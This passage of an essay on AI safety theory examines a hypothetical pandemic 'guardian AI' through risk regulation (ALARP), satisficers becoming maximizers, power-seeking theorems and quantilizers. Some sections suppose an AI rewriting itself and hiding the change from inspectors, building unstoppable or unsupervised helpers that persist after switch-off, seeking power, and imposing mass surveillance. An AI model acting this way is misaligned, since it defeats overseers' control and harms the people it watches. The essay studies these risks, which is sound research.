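The upper limit applies however high the price is. If danger rose tenfold, as imagined earlier, level 2 would fall in the unacceptable band, and the guardian would have to move to level 3 even if everyone put the price at £20,000.

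### Do these duties ratchet upward?

Fingleton argues that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", pushing risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One of his main examples is a target for radiation doses to people outside a nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, starts from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. It combines this with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, this gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from nature and medicine. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08, or four times the target.

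In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

Fingleton also describes operators who add safety measures because arguing with the regulator would cost more. During the assessment of one reactor design, some inspectors pressed for the spent-fuel pool to be moved, and one option needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after much extra time and expense. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. These cases show that excessive precaution happens, but not how common it is.

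HSE calls it a "fallacy" that ALARP requires standards to rise continually. A firm need not adopt a new safety method if its cost is grossly disproportionate, and an older plant may not have to meet modern standards. HSE also accepts weaker controls when evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought.

In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) defends ONR on its behalf, writing that independent assessment is central to its job and that operators seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes ways to do so. She also acknowledges that an outside review found a tendency towards "perfectionism and risk aversion" at ONR. HSE's and Fingleton's accounts could both be accurate, because HSE describes the rule as written and Fingleton describes how cautious people apply it.

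However, the rule as written has no firm stopping point. ONR's inspectors may stop pressing once a risk is broadly acceptable, but the operator must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. Fingleton considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP. He recommended a weaker version, in which the government tells regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" not to. A guardian good at finding reasons might invoke that exception often.

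The British government has accepted Fingleton's recommendations in principle. In March, ministers promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that an expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should apply the bands, and that regulators would issue new guidance in December. They ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the linear no-threshold model or HSE's framework. A separate panel, under Lord Vallance, will oversee the reforms and has held its first meeting, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

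The *Edwards* test is also in dispute. Nail (2025) recounts in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the UK's highest court examined it in 2011. One judge, Lord Mance, called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. Fingleton wants to replace the test with ordinary proportionality. The government has instead promised to define gross disproportion in legislation, and aims to finish any changes by the end of 2026.

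In the United States, an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and its own version of ALARP, "as low as reasonably achievable", and to issue final rules by November 2026. The NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model in 2021, for lack of convincing evidence. The International Commission on Radiological Protection still supports the model for setting policy, while acknowledging that the effects of low doses are uncertain. If some doses of radiation turn out to be harmless, a regulator could stop requiring reductions at that level, but a guardian can't hope for a similar discovery, because no probability of extinction is harmless.

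A machine that doesn't fear blame might avoid some of the over-caution Fingleton describes. But as surveillance becomes cheaper and less noticeable, its apparent cost still falls, and measures that were once grossly disproportionate become compulsory. In the example, the implants avert 7,200 expected deaths a year, worth about 90 pence for each of the 8 billion people. If the guardian comes to believe that people hardly notice the implants, that benefit may be enough to make them compulsory.

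### When the safety measure is the hazard

An upper limit on risk makes an industrial operator give up an activity, but it makes a guardian AI take on more. The operator creates the risk that the rules limit, so if it can't bring that risk below the limit, the regulator can close the plant and end most of the danger. A guardian faces risks that other people create. Its nearest equivalent to closing the plant is to shut down other people's laboratories, or to watch everyone who might build one.

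The bias towards safety is also harder to justify for a guardian. In *Edwards*, the mine owner would have paid for the roof supports while the miners faced the danger, so it made sense to discount the owner's complaints about cost. With a guardian, the people it protects also bear the burden of being watched. A factor of 10 would make them accept ten times as much surveillance for each averted death as they think reasonable.

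Industrial rules also depend on an outside enforcer. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can check an operator's calculations and shut the plant. A guardian AI would itself estimate the risk, choose the safety measure and judge whether the burden was disproportionate. Its builders could instead let an independent body estimate the risk, decide how much weight to give liberty, and refuse measures. But that body might have to rely on the guardian for information, and might be unable to enforce a refusal against a machine that controls the robots.

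HSE's method accounts for the dangers that a safety measure can create. Banning one solvent may lead firms to use a worse one, and better ventilation in a factory may blow the fumes into the neighbourhood. HSE (2025) tells inspectors to subtract from a measure's benefits any risk it transfers to other people. For example, a plant that stores less of a dangerous chemical may need more deliveries by road tanker.

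A guardian would have to subtract the risk that its own power ends in tyranny. The step from level 3 to level 4 lowers the yearly chance of extinction by only 9 in a million, so the guardian would have to estimate the risk of tyranny to within a few chances in a million.

It may be better to treat the guardian itself as the hazardous plant. Its builders are then the operator, its power over people is the hazard, and protection from catastrophe is the benefit, like a reactor's electricity. In this version, the builders must keep the guardian's control as low as reasonably practicable and justify every increase to someone else.

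Proposals for risk thresholds in frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, fit this version well because AI developers create the risk. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies state how much risk is too much and use that figure to set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a system can do before stricter precautions apply. They advise basing most decisions on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The builders of a guardian could similarly set a maximum chance that it fails or escapes control, and not switch it on if the chance is higher. That limit would not determine how much of the world's other risk the guardian should remove.

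If a guardian's builders limit both the world's risk and the guardian's control, a tenfold rise in danger may leave no level of control that meets both limits. Industrial operators can usually meet every limit by closing the plant, but the builders have no such option and would have to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

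## Why might a satisficer build or become a maximizer?

Even a well-chosen threshold limits a guardian AI only while the guardian remains a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may soon stop being one, because becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach the threshold.

### Armstrong's argument

Start with a satisficer that has a utility function U and accepts any action whose expected U reaches a set level. Now put a maximizer of the same U in its place, with the same knowledge and the same powers. At every decision, the maximizer takes the action with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes takes that action and sometimes takes a lesser one that is good enough. So the maximizer can be expected to produce at least as much U as the satisficer would. In symbols, with E for the expected value:

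E[U | a maximizer of U acts] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U acts]

Suppose next that the satisficer has found a strategy, S, that would reach its threshold. S may be long and complicated. The satisficer could also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer, which would then carry out S or something better. For an AI that can already edit its own code, this may be a small change, perhaps deleting the lines that end its search. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their builders write exceptionally good rules against this change.

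The inequality is hard to dispute, given its assumptions, but it doesn't show that a satisficer has a motive to become a maximizer, since a satisficer doesn't seek more U once it has enough. It does imply that if staying a satisficer is good enough, becoming a maximizer is good enough too. Whether the satisficer makes the change depends on its other options and how it chooses among them. Armstrong expects the change because it is easy, which amounts to a guess that an AI looking for a sufficient plan will find "become a maximizer" before it has worked out S. That is plausible for some designs, but much less so for an AI that tries familiar plans first.

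### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where a satisficer has a definite reason to become a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally knows that if she wins she will take the 9, because 9 meets her target. She therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. A maximizer would take the 10 instead, so if she became one she would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so by her own rule she should rewrite herself as a maximizer.

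BruceyB admitted that the case was contrived, and it does depend heavily on the target. Sally has a reason to change only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. She is content as she is with a lower target, and with a higher one she would already refuse the 9 and still expect only 9, so changing wouldn't help. Even within that range, she could raise her target to 10 or make a binding promise to refuse the first offer instead of becoming a maximizer.

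Still, a guardian could easily face a situation in which a low risk in one outcome has to offset a high risk in another. Suppose the pandemic guardian's threshold for the coming year is 1 in 1,000. There is an even chance that a new technique will spread and put the risk at 1.9 in 1,000, whatever the guardian does. If the technique doesn't spread, level 1 will leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the guardian foresees that it would stop there. Its expected risk is then 1.45 in 1,000, which is over the threshold. If it were sure to go on to level 2, its expected risk would be exactly 1 in 1,000. The guardian therefore has a reason to change itself in advance. It could meet the threshold either by committing itself to level 2, and so monitoring 8 million people, or by becoming a maximizer, and so monitoring 8 billion.

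Other commenters argued that Sally runs into trouble because she chooses one move at a time. If she chose a whole strategy before the show and stuck to it, she would choose "refuse the 9" and have no need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this as more bad news, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. A commenter replied that it would still be closer to the original satisficer, because it can use the same tie-breaking rule as before wherever several strategies reach the level. That seems right, since Sally's show leaves her only one sufficient strategy and most situations are less strict. Armstrong still worried that an agent with limited computing power might become a maximizer as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out every strategy beforehand.

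### Reasons to stay a satisficer

A satisficer that already expects to reach its level has no reason to rewrite itself. This is a serious objection to the claim in Armstrong's title, though the commenter who raised it thought satisficers would often be below their level. A guardian starts out below its level, since nobody would need to switch it on if the risk were already acceptable, and it falls below again whenever the danger rises. Even when it is comfortably above its level, it has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, and a routine upgrade that made it search for plans more thoroughly might turn it into one by accident.

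Capping utility blocks the change more firmly. Suppose paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to Sally. As a maximizer of paperclips she could win 10, but she would value them as 9, so her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she changes. In other cases the change would leave her worse off, because an uncapped maximizer takes gambles that a capped one rejects. An agent with capped utility therefore has good reason not to become or build an uncapped one. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, just of a different function. Like Bostrom's AI, it would never finish checking its paperclips. He and his critic ended up agreeing that they were mostly arguing about the word "satisficer".

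A satisficer with several targets is better protected against becoming a maximizer. If the guardian must keep the yearly risk below 1 in 1,000 and also monitor fewer than a million people, becoming a maximizer of safety would no longer meet its targets, because that maximizer would watch everyone. The guardian could still become a maximizer of whichever margin was smaller, on risk or on monitoring. This would meet both targets but sacrifice anything that neither covers. The more kinds of harm the targets cover, the harder it is to meet them all by doing damage somewhere else.

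Armstrong allowed an exception for a world in which others punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Suppose the guardian's overseers inspect its code and switch it off if they find that it has become a maximizer. Without a guardian, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100, while an undetected maximizer would reduce it to 1 in a million. If the chance of detection is above about 10%, rewriting itself leaves the expected risk above the guardian's threshold of 1 in 1,000, so it has to find another plan. If the chance is lower, rewriting itself still meets the threshold. The deterrent therefore depends on how well the inspectors can detect the change and how well the guardian can hide it.

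### Helpers that don't stop

These replies defeat the claim that satisficers in general want to become maximizers. They are much less effective against the weaker claim that building a maximizing helper is often an easy way to reach the threshold, and that the threshold doesn't rule it out. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the actual problem, because the helper may keep going unsupervised after the satisficer reaches its threshold. Another pointed out that a satisficer could build a maximizer even if it couldn't modify its own code. Even a helper that wasn't a maximizer could do enormous damage, such as a simple machine that made paperclips and copies of itself.

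A traveller who wants a 95% chance of catching her plane could leave home three hours ahead. She could also call an assistant and tell him to do whatever gives her the best chance of being on that flight. The call takes a minute and more than meets her 95% target, but the assistant will make her sleep in the terminal because that reduces the risk of missing the flight even further.

Helpers without a stopping point are attractive because they are easy to specify. "Make this risk as small as possible" is a short instruction, while "make it small enough, and don't do anything strange on the way" takes a great deal of work to spell out. The maximizing helper also gives a wide margin of safety if the satisficer has misjudged how well the helper will perform. A later forum post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, traces the fault to the satisficer's rule, which was supposed to free an agent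 from chasing the most extreme plan but doesn't stop it from following that plan. (An agent that must keep expected utility inside a range, as in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, has no immediate reason to change.)

Even at level 1, a guardian would have to delegate to separate systems that screen orders for synthetic genes, watch laboratories and follow up suspicions. Suppose it must bring the yearly risk down to 1 in 1,000, and it tells one of these systems to minimize the chance that anyone obtains a dangerous sequence. The guardian forecasts that this will reduce the risk to 1 in a million, well inside its threshold, so it adds no further measures. But the helper has no threshold, so it extends its monitoring from the orders to the customers' messages, and then to everyone the customers know, until it is watching 8 billion people. The guardian has kept to its rule, and an overseer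 who reviewed only the guardian's decisions would see one modest instruction.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a small formal example of an agent that doesn't care whether anyone can stop its sub-agent. The agent makes cars and can pause production to build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent. It can build a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that doesn't, and both take the same resources to build. After people press the stop button, the agent sends the signal to any sub-agent that can receive it. But in one version of the design, it is indifferent about which kind it builds. A modified version avoids building the unstoppable kind. Neither version is a satisficer, but a satisficer would be just as indifferent if both kinds of sub-agent met its threshold.

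Tyler faces the same difficulty in *Stopping Superintelligence* when he asks how to switch off a very capable machine. Someone has to define which things are part of the machine, or its owners might turn it off and find many of its helpers and contractors still working on the task. Tyler proposes making the machine count any helper it builds as part of itself and keep track of outside contractors so that it can tell them to stop. Before the switch-off, it would enter a quiet state in which its utility depends on not doing its earlier work, which gives it a reason to recall its helpers and contractors.

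Tyler expects these steps to be "pretty effective", though not to remove all risk. They work best for helpers that have an off switch. A guardian might also reach its threshold by persuading governments to set up a permanent security agency, and it is unclear whether that agency counts as a helper or how the guardian could recall it. Tyler also describes a dilemma about the time after the guardian is switched off. A machine that cares about that time has a reason to leave helpers behind, but one that doesn't can let its problems pile up until just after the switch-off date. Goertzel's Nanny, which must hand over control within 200 years, would face the same dilemma.

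### Retargetability

Some satisficers may tend to gather power without rewriting themselves or building anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that under many decision rules, including satisficing, most utility functions favour options that keep the agent's power, which is roughly the range of outcomes it can still bring about. This tendency comes from a property called retargetability.

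A decision rule takes a setting, such as a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent chooses each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a fixed way of swapping utilities between outcomes such that whenever the rule favours A over B, it favours B over A after the swap. If there are n such swaps, and they never lead to the same setting twice, the rule is retargetable in n ways. The theorem is that, for any setting, at least n times as many reshufflings of its utilities among the outcomes favour B over A as favour A over B. The proof matches each reshuffling that favours A with n different ones that favour B.

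In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost (set A), or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple (set B). The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The maximizer picks the outcome worth 10, and the satisficer picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of ghost | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Chance that a maximizer survives | Chance that a satisficer survives |
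|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive. Averaged over all six cases, each survives two-thirds of the time, the same rate as an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random. Survival is more common because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, and the threshold doesn't change that. If going right led to 500 fruits, both averages would be 500 out of 501. More generally, Turner (2022) writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

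The result extends to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Even an agent that always chose the worst outcome would tend to keep Pac-Man alive, because most ways of reshuffling the utilities assign the lowest one to a fruit.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent must choose among final outcomes it can reach, which excludes a clumsy agent that presses buttons at random and would probably meet the ghost early. The larger set of outcomes must contain copies of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling outcomes turns the smaller set into part of the larger. And the satisficer must pick with equal probability from everything that is good enough. The forum post that announced the paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, accordingly limits the claim to satisficers "as I formalized them".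 The claim therefore doesn't cover Simon's house seller, who takes the first good offer, or a guardian that always takes the least burdensome sufficient action.

"Most" in the theorem refers to reshuffled utility functions, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that any particular agent will seek power. Calculating that probability would require assuming how likely the agent is to have each utility function. Treating them all as equally likely would be unrealistic, because builders don't choose utility functions at random, and many reshufflings of a guardian's utility function would make it prefer a plague. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

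Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes this objection, mainly against an earlier theorem about optimal agents that Turner and Tadepalli generalized. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most reshufflings of the correct moral values would favour harming her, but this is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to do it. One weakness of the analogy is that it assumes decent values, while people worry about AI partly because nobody knows how to give it such values reliably. Thorstad replies that this difficulty has to be argued for separately, because counting reshufflings doesn't establish it.

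He also questions whether the number of outcomes is a good guide to an agent's behaviour. Suppose designers replace an agent's single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would favour Dreamland over staying in the world. Either a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same, in which case counting them is a poor way to predict what it will do, or designers could easily get agents to withdraw from the world by adding such states.

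The number of plans at each level of control can still matter if a particular guardian breaks ties at random. All four levels meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the guardian's restraint depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Suppose it knows one workable plan at level 1, ten at level 2, 100 at level 3 and 1,000 at level 4, because more sensors and robots can be combined in more ways. If it picks at random from these 1,111 plans, it has a 90% chance of choosing level 4 and less than a 0.1% chance of choosing level 1. If it first treats all the plans at one level as a single option, each level has a 25% chance.

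A guardian could break ties using something other than expected utility, such as how often people have chosen each action. The general result would then not apply, because it requires a rule that depends only on expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli do prove their result for quantilizers, but they assume a uniform base distribution, in which a plan nobody has tried is as likely as one people use every day.

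## How does a quantilizer choose, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer also picks at random, but it weights each action by how likely people are to take it. This weighting makes a large difference for the guardian that knows 1,111 plans, 1,000 of them at level 4. If the base distribution treats every plan as equally likely, as in Turner and Tadepalli's proof, a quantilizer always chooses a level 4 plan, even with q as high as 0.9. If the base distribution instead comes from public health officials who would choose a level 4 plan once in 1,000 decisions, all the level 4 plans together make up one thousandth of the distribution. Inventing a million more variations of them wouldn't increase that share.

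### Taylor's definition

To apply Jessica Taylor's 2015 definition with q set at 0.1, a guardian could draw 1,000 plans from a model of what officials would do, with likelier plans drawn more often. It would then estimate the expected utility of each plan and choose one of the top 100 at random.

In symbols, let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Then:

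Q(a) = p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and Q(a) = 0 if a is below it

Dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1 again. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the leftover probability. If several actions tie at the cut-off, Turner and Tadepalli's version divides the leftover among them in proportion to p(a).

When q is 1, the guardian discards no actions and imitates the officials, including their mistakes. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the officials might take. MIRI describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function can lead it to do better than people usually do, and the base distribution steers it away from strategies that people would find bizarre.

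### The ceiling on hidden costs

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q at 0.1, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of taking an action that officials take once in 1,000 decisions.

The guarantee follows in one step. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. To find the expected hidden cost, multiply each action's cost by its probability and add up the results:

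Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The sum on the far right is the expected hidden cost of imitating the officials. So a quantilizer with q at 0.1 has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times theirs, and one with q at 0.01 has at most 100 times. An advantage over a list of penalties is that the builders don't need to know the hidden costs, because c(a) plays no part in the agent's choice.

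Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the officials' plans would be disastrous in a way the utility function doesn't measure. The chance that the guardian picks one is at most 1% when q is 0.1 and 10% when q is 0.01. When q is 0.001, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

These figures are upper limits, and the true chance may be much lower. The chance is zero if all the disastrous plans score too low on the utility function to make the top fraction, and it reaches the limit only if they all score high enough. The guardian may often face the second case, because the plans that prevent the most pandemics include the ones that control people most tightly.

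### Hidden benefits

The guarantee requires that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that no action does good that the utility function leaves out. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the officials' plans do hidden good worth 10 lives each, perhaps by earning public trust, and one in ten does hidden harm worth 90. The average hidden cost is zero, so with q at 0.1 the guarantee would limit the quantilizer's expected hidden cost to ten times zero, which is zero. But if the harmful tenth scores best, the quantilizer chooses only from that tenth, and its hidden cost is 90 lives every time.

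*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cover limited hidden benefits. If no action's hidden benefit exceeds B, and the officials' average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q + B(1 − q)/q. With k at 0, B at 10 and q at 0.1, the bound is 90, as in the example.

He also worked out when a quantilizer is the wrong choice. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either pure imitation or pure maximizing has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Ryan Carey's forum post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, applies this last case to a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects that nobody sees. A guardian with worldwide responsibilities seems to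 have a task much like that, while one with a single narrow job, such as screening orders for synthetic genes, might fit Taylor's assumption better.

### Why no other rule does better

Many rules could keep the expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor proved that, among rules that do so for every possible hidden cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

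The first shows that such a rule can't make any single action more than 1/q times as likely as it is when officials choose. Suppose q is 0.1 and a rule gives a 2% chance to an action that officials take 0.1% of the time, making it 20 times as likely. If this action has a hidden cost of 1,000 lives and every other action has none, the expected hidden cost is one life for the officials and 20 for the rule, twice the 10 that the limit allows. The same argument excludes any rule that makes any action even slightly more than 1/q times as likely.

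The second step is to find the way of choosing that gives the highest expected utility within those limits, which cap the probability of each action a at p(a)/q. The agent gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is exactly a quantilizer. Any other allocation gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, so moving probability from the worse action to the better one would raise the expected utility.

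The proof also shows why the agent must choose at random. Carey points out that an agent that instead maximizes the sum of a usefulness score and a score for resembling human behaviour tends to settle on one fixed action. If people rarely take that action, the agent has gone far over the limit, and there is no ceiling on the harm.

The quantilizer keeps the plans it ranks highest, even though these are probably the most suspicious. On Taylor's assumptions, choosing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead would lower the expected utility without lowering the ceiling on expected harm, because the hidden harm could be anywhere, including in that range. Cutting off the top does help if the builders know that the harm is concentrated there. If they know precisely how the utility function's errors are distributed, they can even calculate the best percentile and choose it every time instead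 of choosing at random, but small mistakes about those errors can change the answer a great deal. If they know only that they don't want universal surveillance, they could forbid it.

### When the top fraction is mediocre or harmful

The guarantee doesn't determine which q the builders should use, and Stuart Armstrong described cases in which a quantilizer fails as a result. If q is too large, the top fraction is full of mediocre plans. For example, a guardian that samples from the better half of what officials do may spend its time setting up working groups. If q is too small, every plan left may be harmful, because the few highest-scoring plans got their scores by causing damage that the score doesn't count.

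Armstrong's examples are consistent with the guarantee. If the top 1% of plans are all harmful, the officials would do harm in at least 1 of every 100 decisions, so the ceiling at q = 0.01 is 100%. The builders need a q larger than the share of harmful plans but small enough to exclude the mediocre ones. But they can't measure that share, because the harm is hidden by definition.

In another of Armstrong's cases, no value of q helps, because the only way to score well is to do harm. He says the builders have then chosen a terrible utility function. That seems fair, but it means quantilization can't make a guardian safe if its goal is badly wrong. It protects against a goal that is roughly right for ordinary actions and goes wrong at the extremes.

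Tom Everitt and colleagues found something similar in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which deals with agents whose reward signal is false in some situations. Picking at random among high-reward situations may be more robust when those situations greatly outnumber the ones with false rewards. They left open whether an agent could adjust its own cut-off as it gained experience. Letting a guardian do so would be as risky as letting it adjust its own threshold.

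Armstrong suggested letting the agent choose among all actions that score within some margin of the best one, instead of from a fixed fraction. This makes a mediocre result less likely, but makes it more likely that every action in the set is harmful. He also suggested arranging the surroundings so that a safe plan already scores close to the maximum. For example, someone who wants one paperclip from an AI could cap its utility at one paperclip and leave some wire and simple tools nearby. If one safe plan nearly reaches the cap, many similar ones probably do too, and they fill the top fraction. People could do something similar for a guardian by stockpiling vaccines and building good laboratories before they switch it on, so that ordinary public health measures come close to the best achievable result.

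### A maximizer with a short message

Another objection starts by converting q into bits of information. One bit is enough to pick one half of a list, so a quantilizer with q = ½ uses one bit of selection. In general it uses log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 at q = 0.1, 6.6 at q = 0.01 and 10 at q = 0.001.

One critic argued that a quantilizer is a maximizer with a strict limit on its output. In a numbered list of 1,024 plans drawn at random from the base distribution, on average one belongs to the top 1/1,024 of the distribution. A perfect maximizer limited to a ten-bit message can name any plan on the list, so it names the best one and does about as well as a quantilizer with q at 1/1,024. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that fits in ten bits makes up roughly 1/1,024 of it, and a quantilizer with about that q will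 do as well. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had mostly found the idea unsatisfactory, so the critic counted quantilizers as a failure too.

The two agents are equivalent only in how well they score on the stated goal. How safe they are depends on what a short message can express. In a general-purpose programming language, a few lines might describe a program that searches for the most effective plan and carries it out. In a code based on officials' habits, rarer plans need longer messages, and a plan that officials would adopt once in a million decisions needs about 20 bits. Ten bits of selection can't make such a plan likely. Even the maximizer with the numbered list is safe in this sense if the list is a fresh random sample of officials' plans. It can choose only plans on the list, so no plan becomes more than 1,024 times as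 likely as before.

The translation into bits is still useful because it shows how little the guardian's intelligence can influence its choice. With q at 0.1, the utility function contributes about as much information as the answers to three or four yes-or-no questions.

More selection also takes more computation. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers quantilizers built from generative models, which are trained to produce the kind of text or actions that people produce. The simplest method draws many samples and keeps the best, and each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed. Twenty bits would take about a million samples, and the guardian would have to evaluate every one. Jermyn suspected that developers would gain more by spending the money on a larger model. *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as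 more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Could it do a guardian's job?

Taylor asked whether an organization could use an agent this mild to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects, but she left the question open.

The bound that limits the chance of disaster also limits the chance of success. Suppose one in a million of the plans that officials might adopt would shut down a secret AI project. With q at 0.001, the guardian's chance of picking such a plan is at most 1 in 1,000. To be nearly sure of success, it would need q at one in a million. The guarantee would then give no protection against any disaster that officials cause at least once in a million decisions.

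The prospects are much better if workable plans are common and disastrous ones are very rare. If 1 in 100 plans would work and 1 in 100,000 would be disastrous, a guardian with q at 0.01 will almost certainly choose a plan that works, provided its utility function recognises such plans. Its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 1,000. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) considered the main problem with quantilizers to be the difficulty of finding a base distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task but from which a completely random draw is still safe.

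In the four-level example, suppose officials would choose level 1 in 90% of cases, level 2 in 9%, level 3 in 0.9% and level 4 in 0.1%. The guardian makes one choice for the coming year, and its utility function counts only expected deaths from the pandemic.

| q | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | People monitored (average) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 16 million | 7.3 million |
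| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 159 million | 727,000 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.5 billion | 73,000 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8 billion | 8,000 |

Each time q falls tenfold, expected deaths fall about tenfold, and the chance of universal surveillance rises tenfold until it reaches 100%. With q at 0.1, the guardian most often monitors 8 million people, but the average is 159 million, half of which comes from the 1% chance that it monitors everybody.

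To choose among these rows, the builders need an estimate of how much hidden harm the officials' own choices do. Suppose it averages the equivalent of 16,000 deaths a year, as it would if monitoring 1,000 people for a year were as bad as one death. With q at 0.1, the hidden harm is then at most 160,000, and the total, including the pandemic, is at most about 887,000. The total could reach 1.7 million with q at 0.01, 16 million with q at 0.001, and 7.3 million with pure imitation, so q = 0.1 has the best guarantee. If the officials' hidden harm were only 1,000 deaths a year, q = 0.01 would be best, and if it were a million, pure imitation would be.

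*When to use quantilization* argues that lowering q is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions do much better than average. In the example they do, because each level leaves a tenth of the risk of the one below. If level 2 were only slightly safer than level 1, imitation would usually have the better guarantee. Carey concludes that the "jury is still out" on whether a quantilizer could do tasks important enough to change the world's prospects. Among other things, the task must be one where doing somewhat better than a human is enough.

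Jermyn is more pessimistic, arguing that a quantilizer gains power only by moving away from the behaviour people trust, so it becomes more dangerous to the same extent. Asking the underlying model to imitate an exceptionally capable person has the same drawback, since such a person can also do more damage. A commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than an unrestricted optimizer, not safer than the human-like model inside it, and that this depends on the human-like behaviour being safe and the task not requiring much filtering.

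Taylor suggested improving the method with what she called targeted impact. According to MIRI, the builders would require the agent to have low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. A guardian might then be free to act forcefully against a particular virus while staying close to ordinary behaviour in how it treats people. Jermyn wrote that he couldn't see where the improvement came from, since the resulting algorithm looked the same to him, and he asked readers to explain it.

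For the pandemic guardian, q = 0.1 looks like a tolerable compromise, because officials already know how to screen gene orders and inspect laboratories. Shutting down a hidden AI project is a harder case, since few officials have tried anything like it, and the share of workable plans depends on whose behaviour the builders choose as the base distribution.

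## Whose actions should a guardian imitate if no human has done its job?

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its hidden harm only relative to the harm done by the people whose actions it samples. That limit is high if those people would often do harm, and unknown if the builders have misjudged how they would act. No person or institution has ever policed the whole world with a guardian's knowledge and reach, so the builders have no record to copy. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where "trusted" distributions would come from but doesn't answer it.

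### Inspectors, health officers, police, governments and panels

Several groups have done parts of a guardian's job, and they differ in what they treat as ordinary.

| Whose actions | Ordinary work | Record with unusual power |
|---|---|---|
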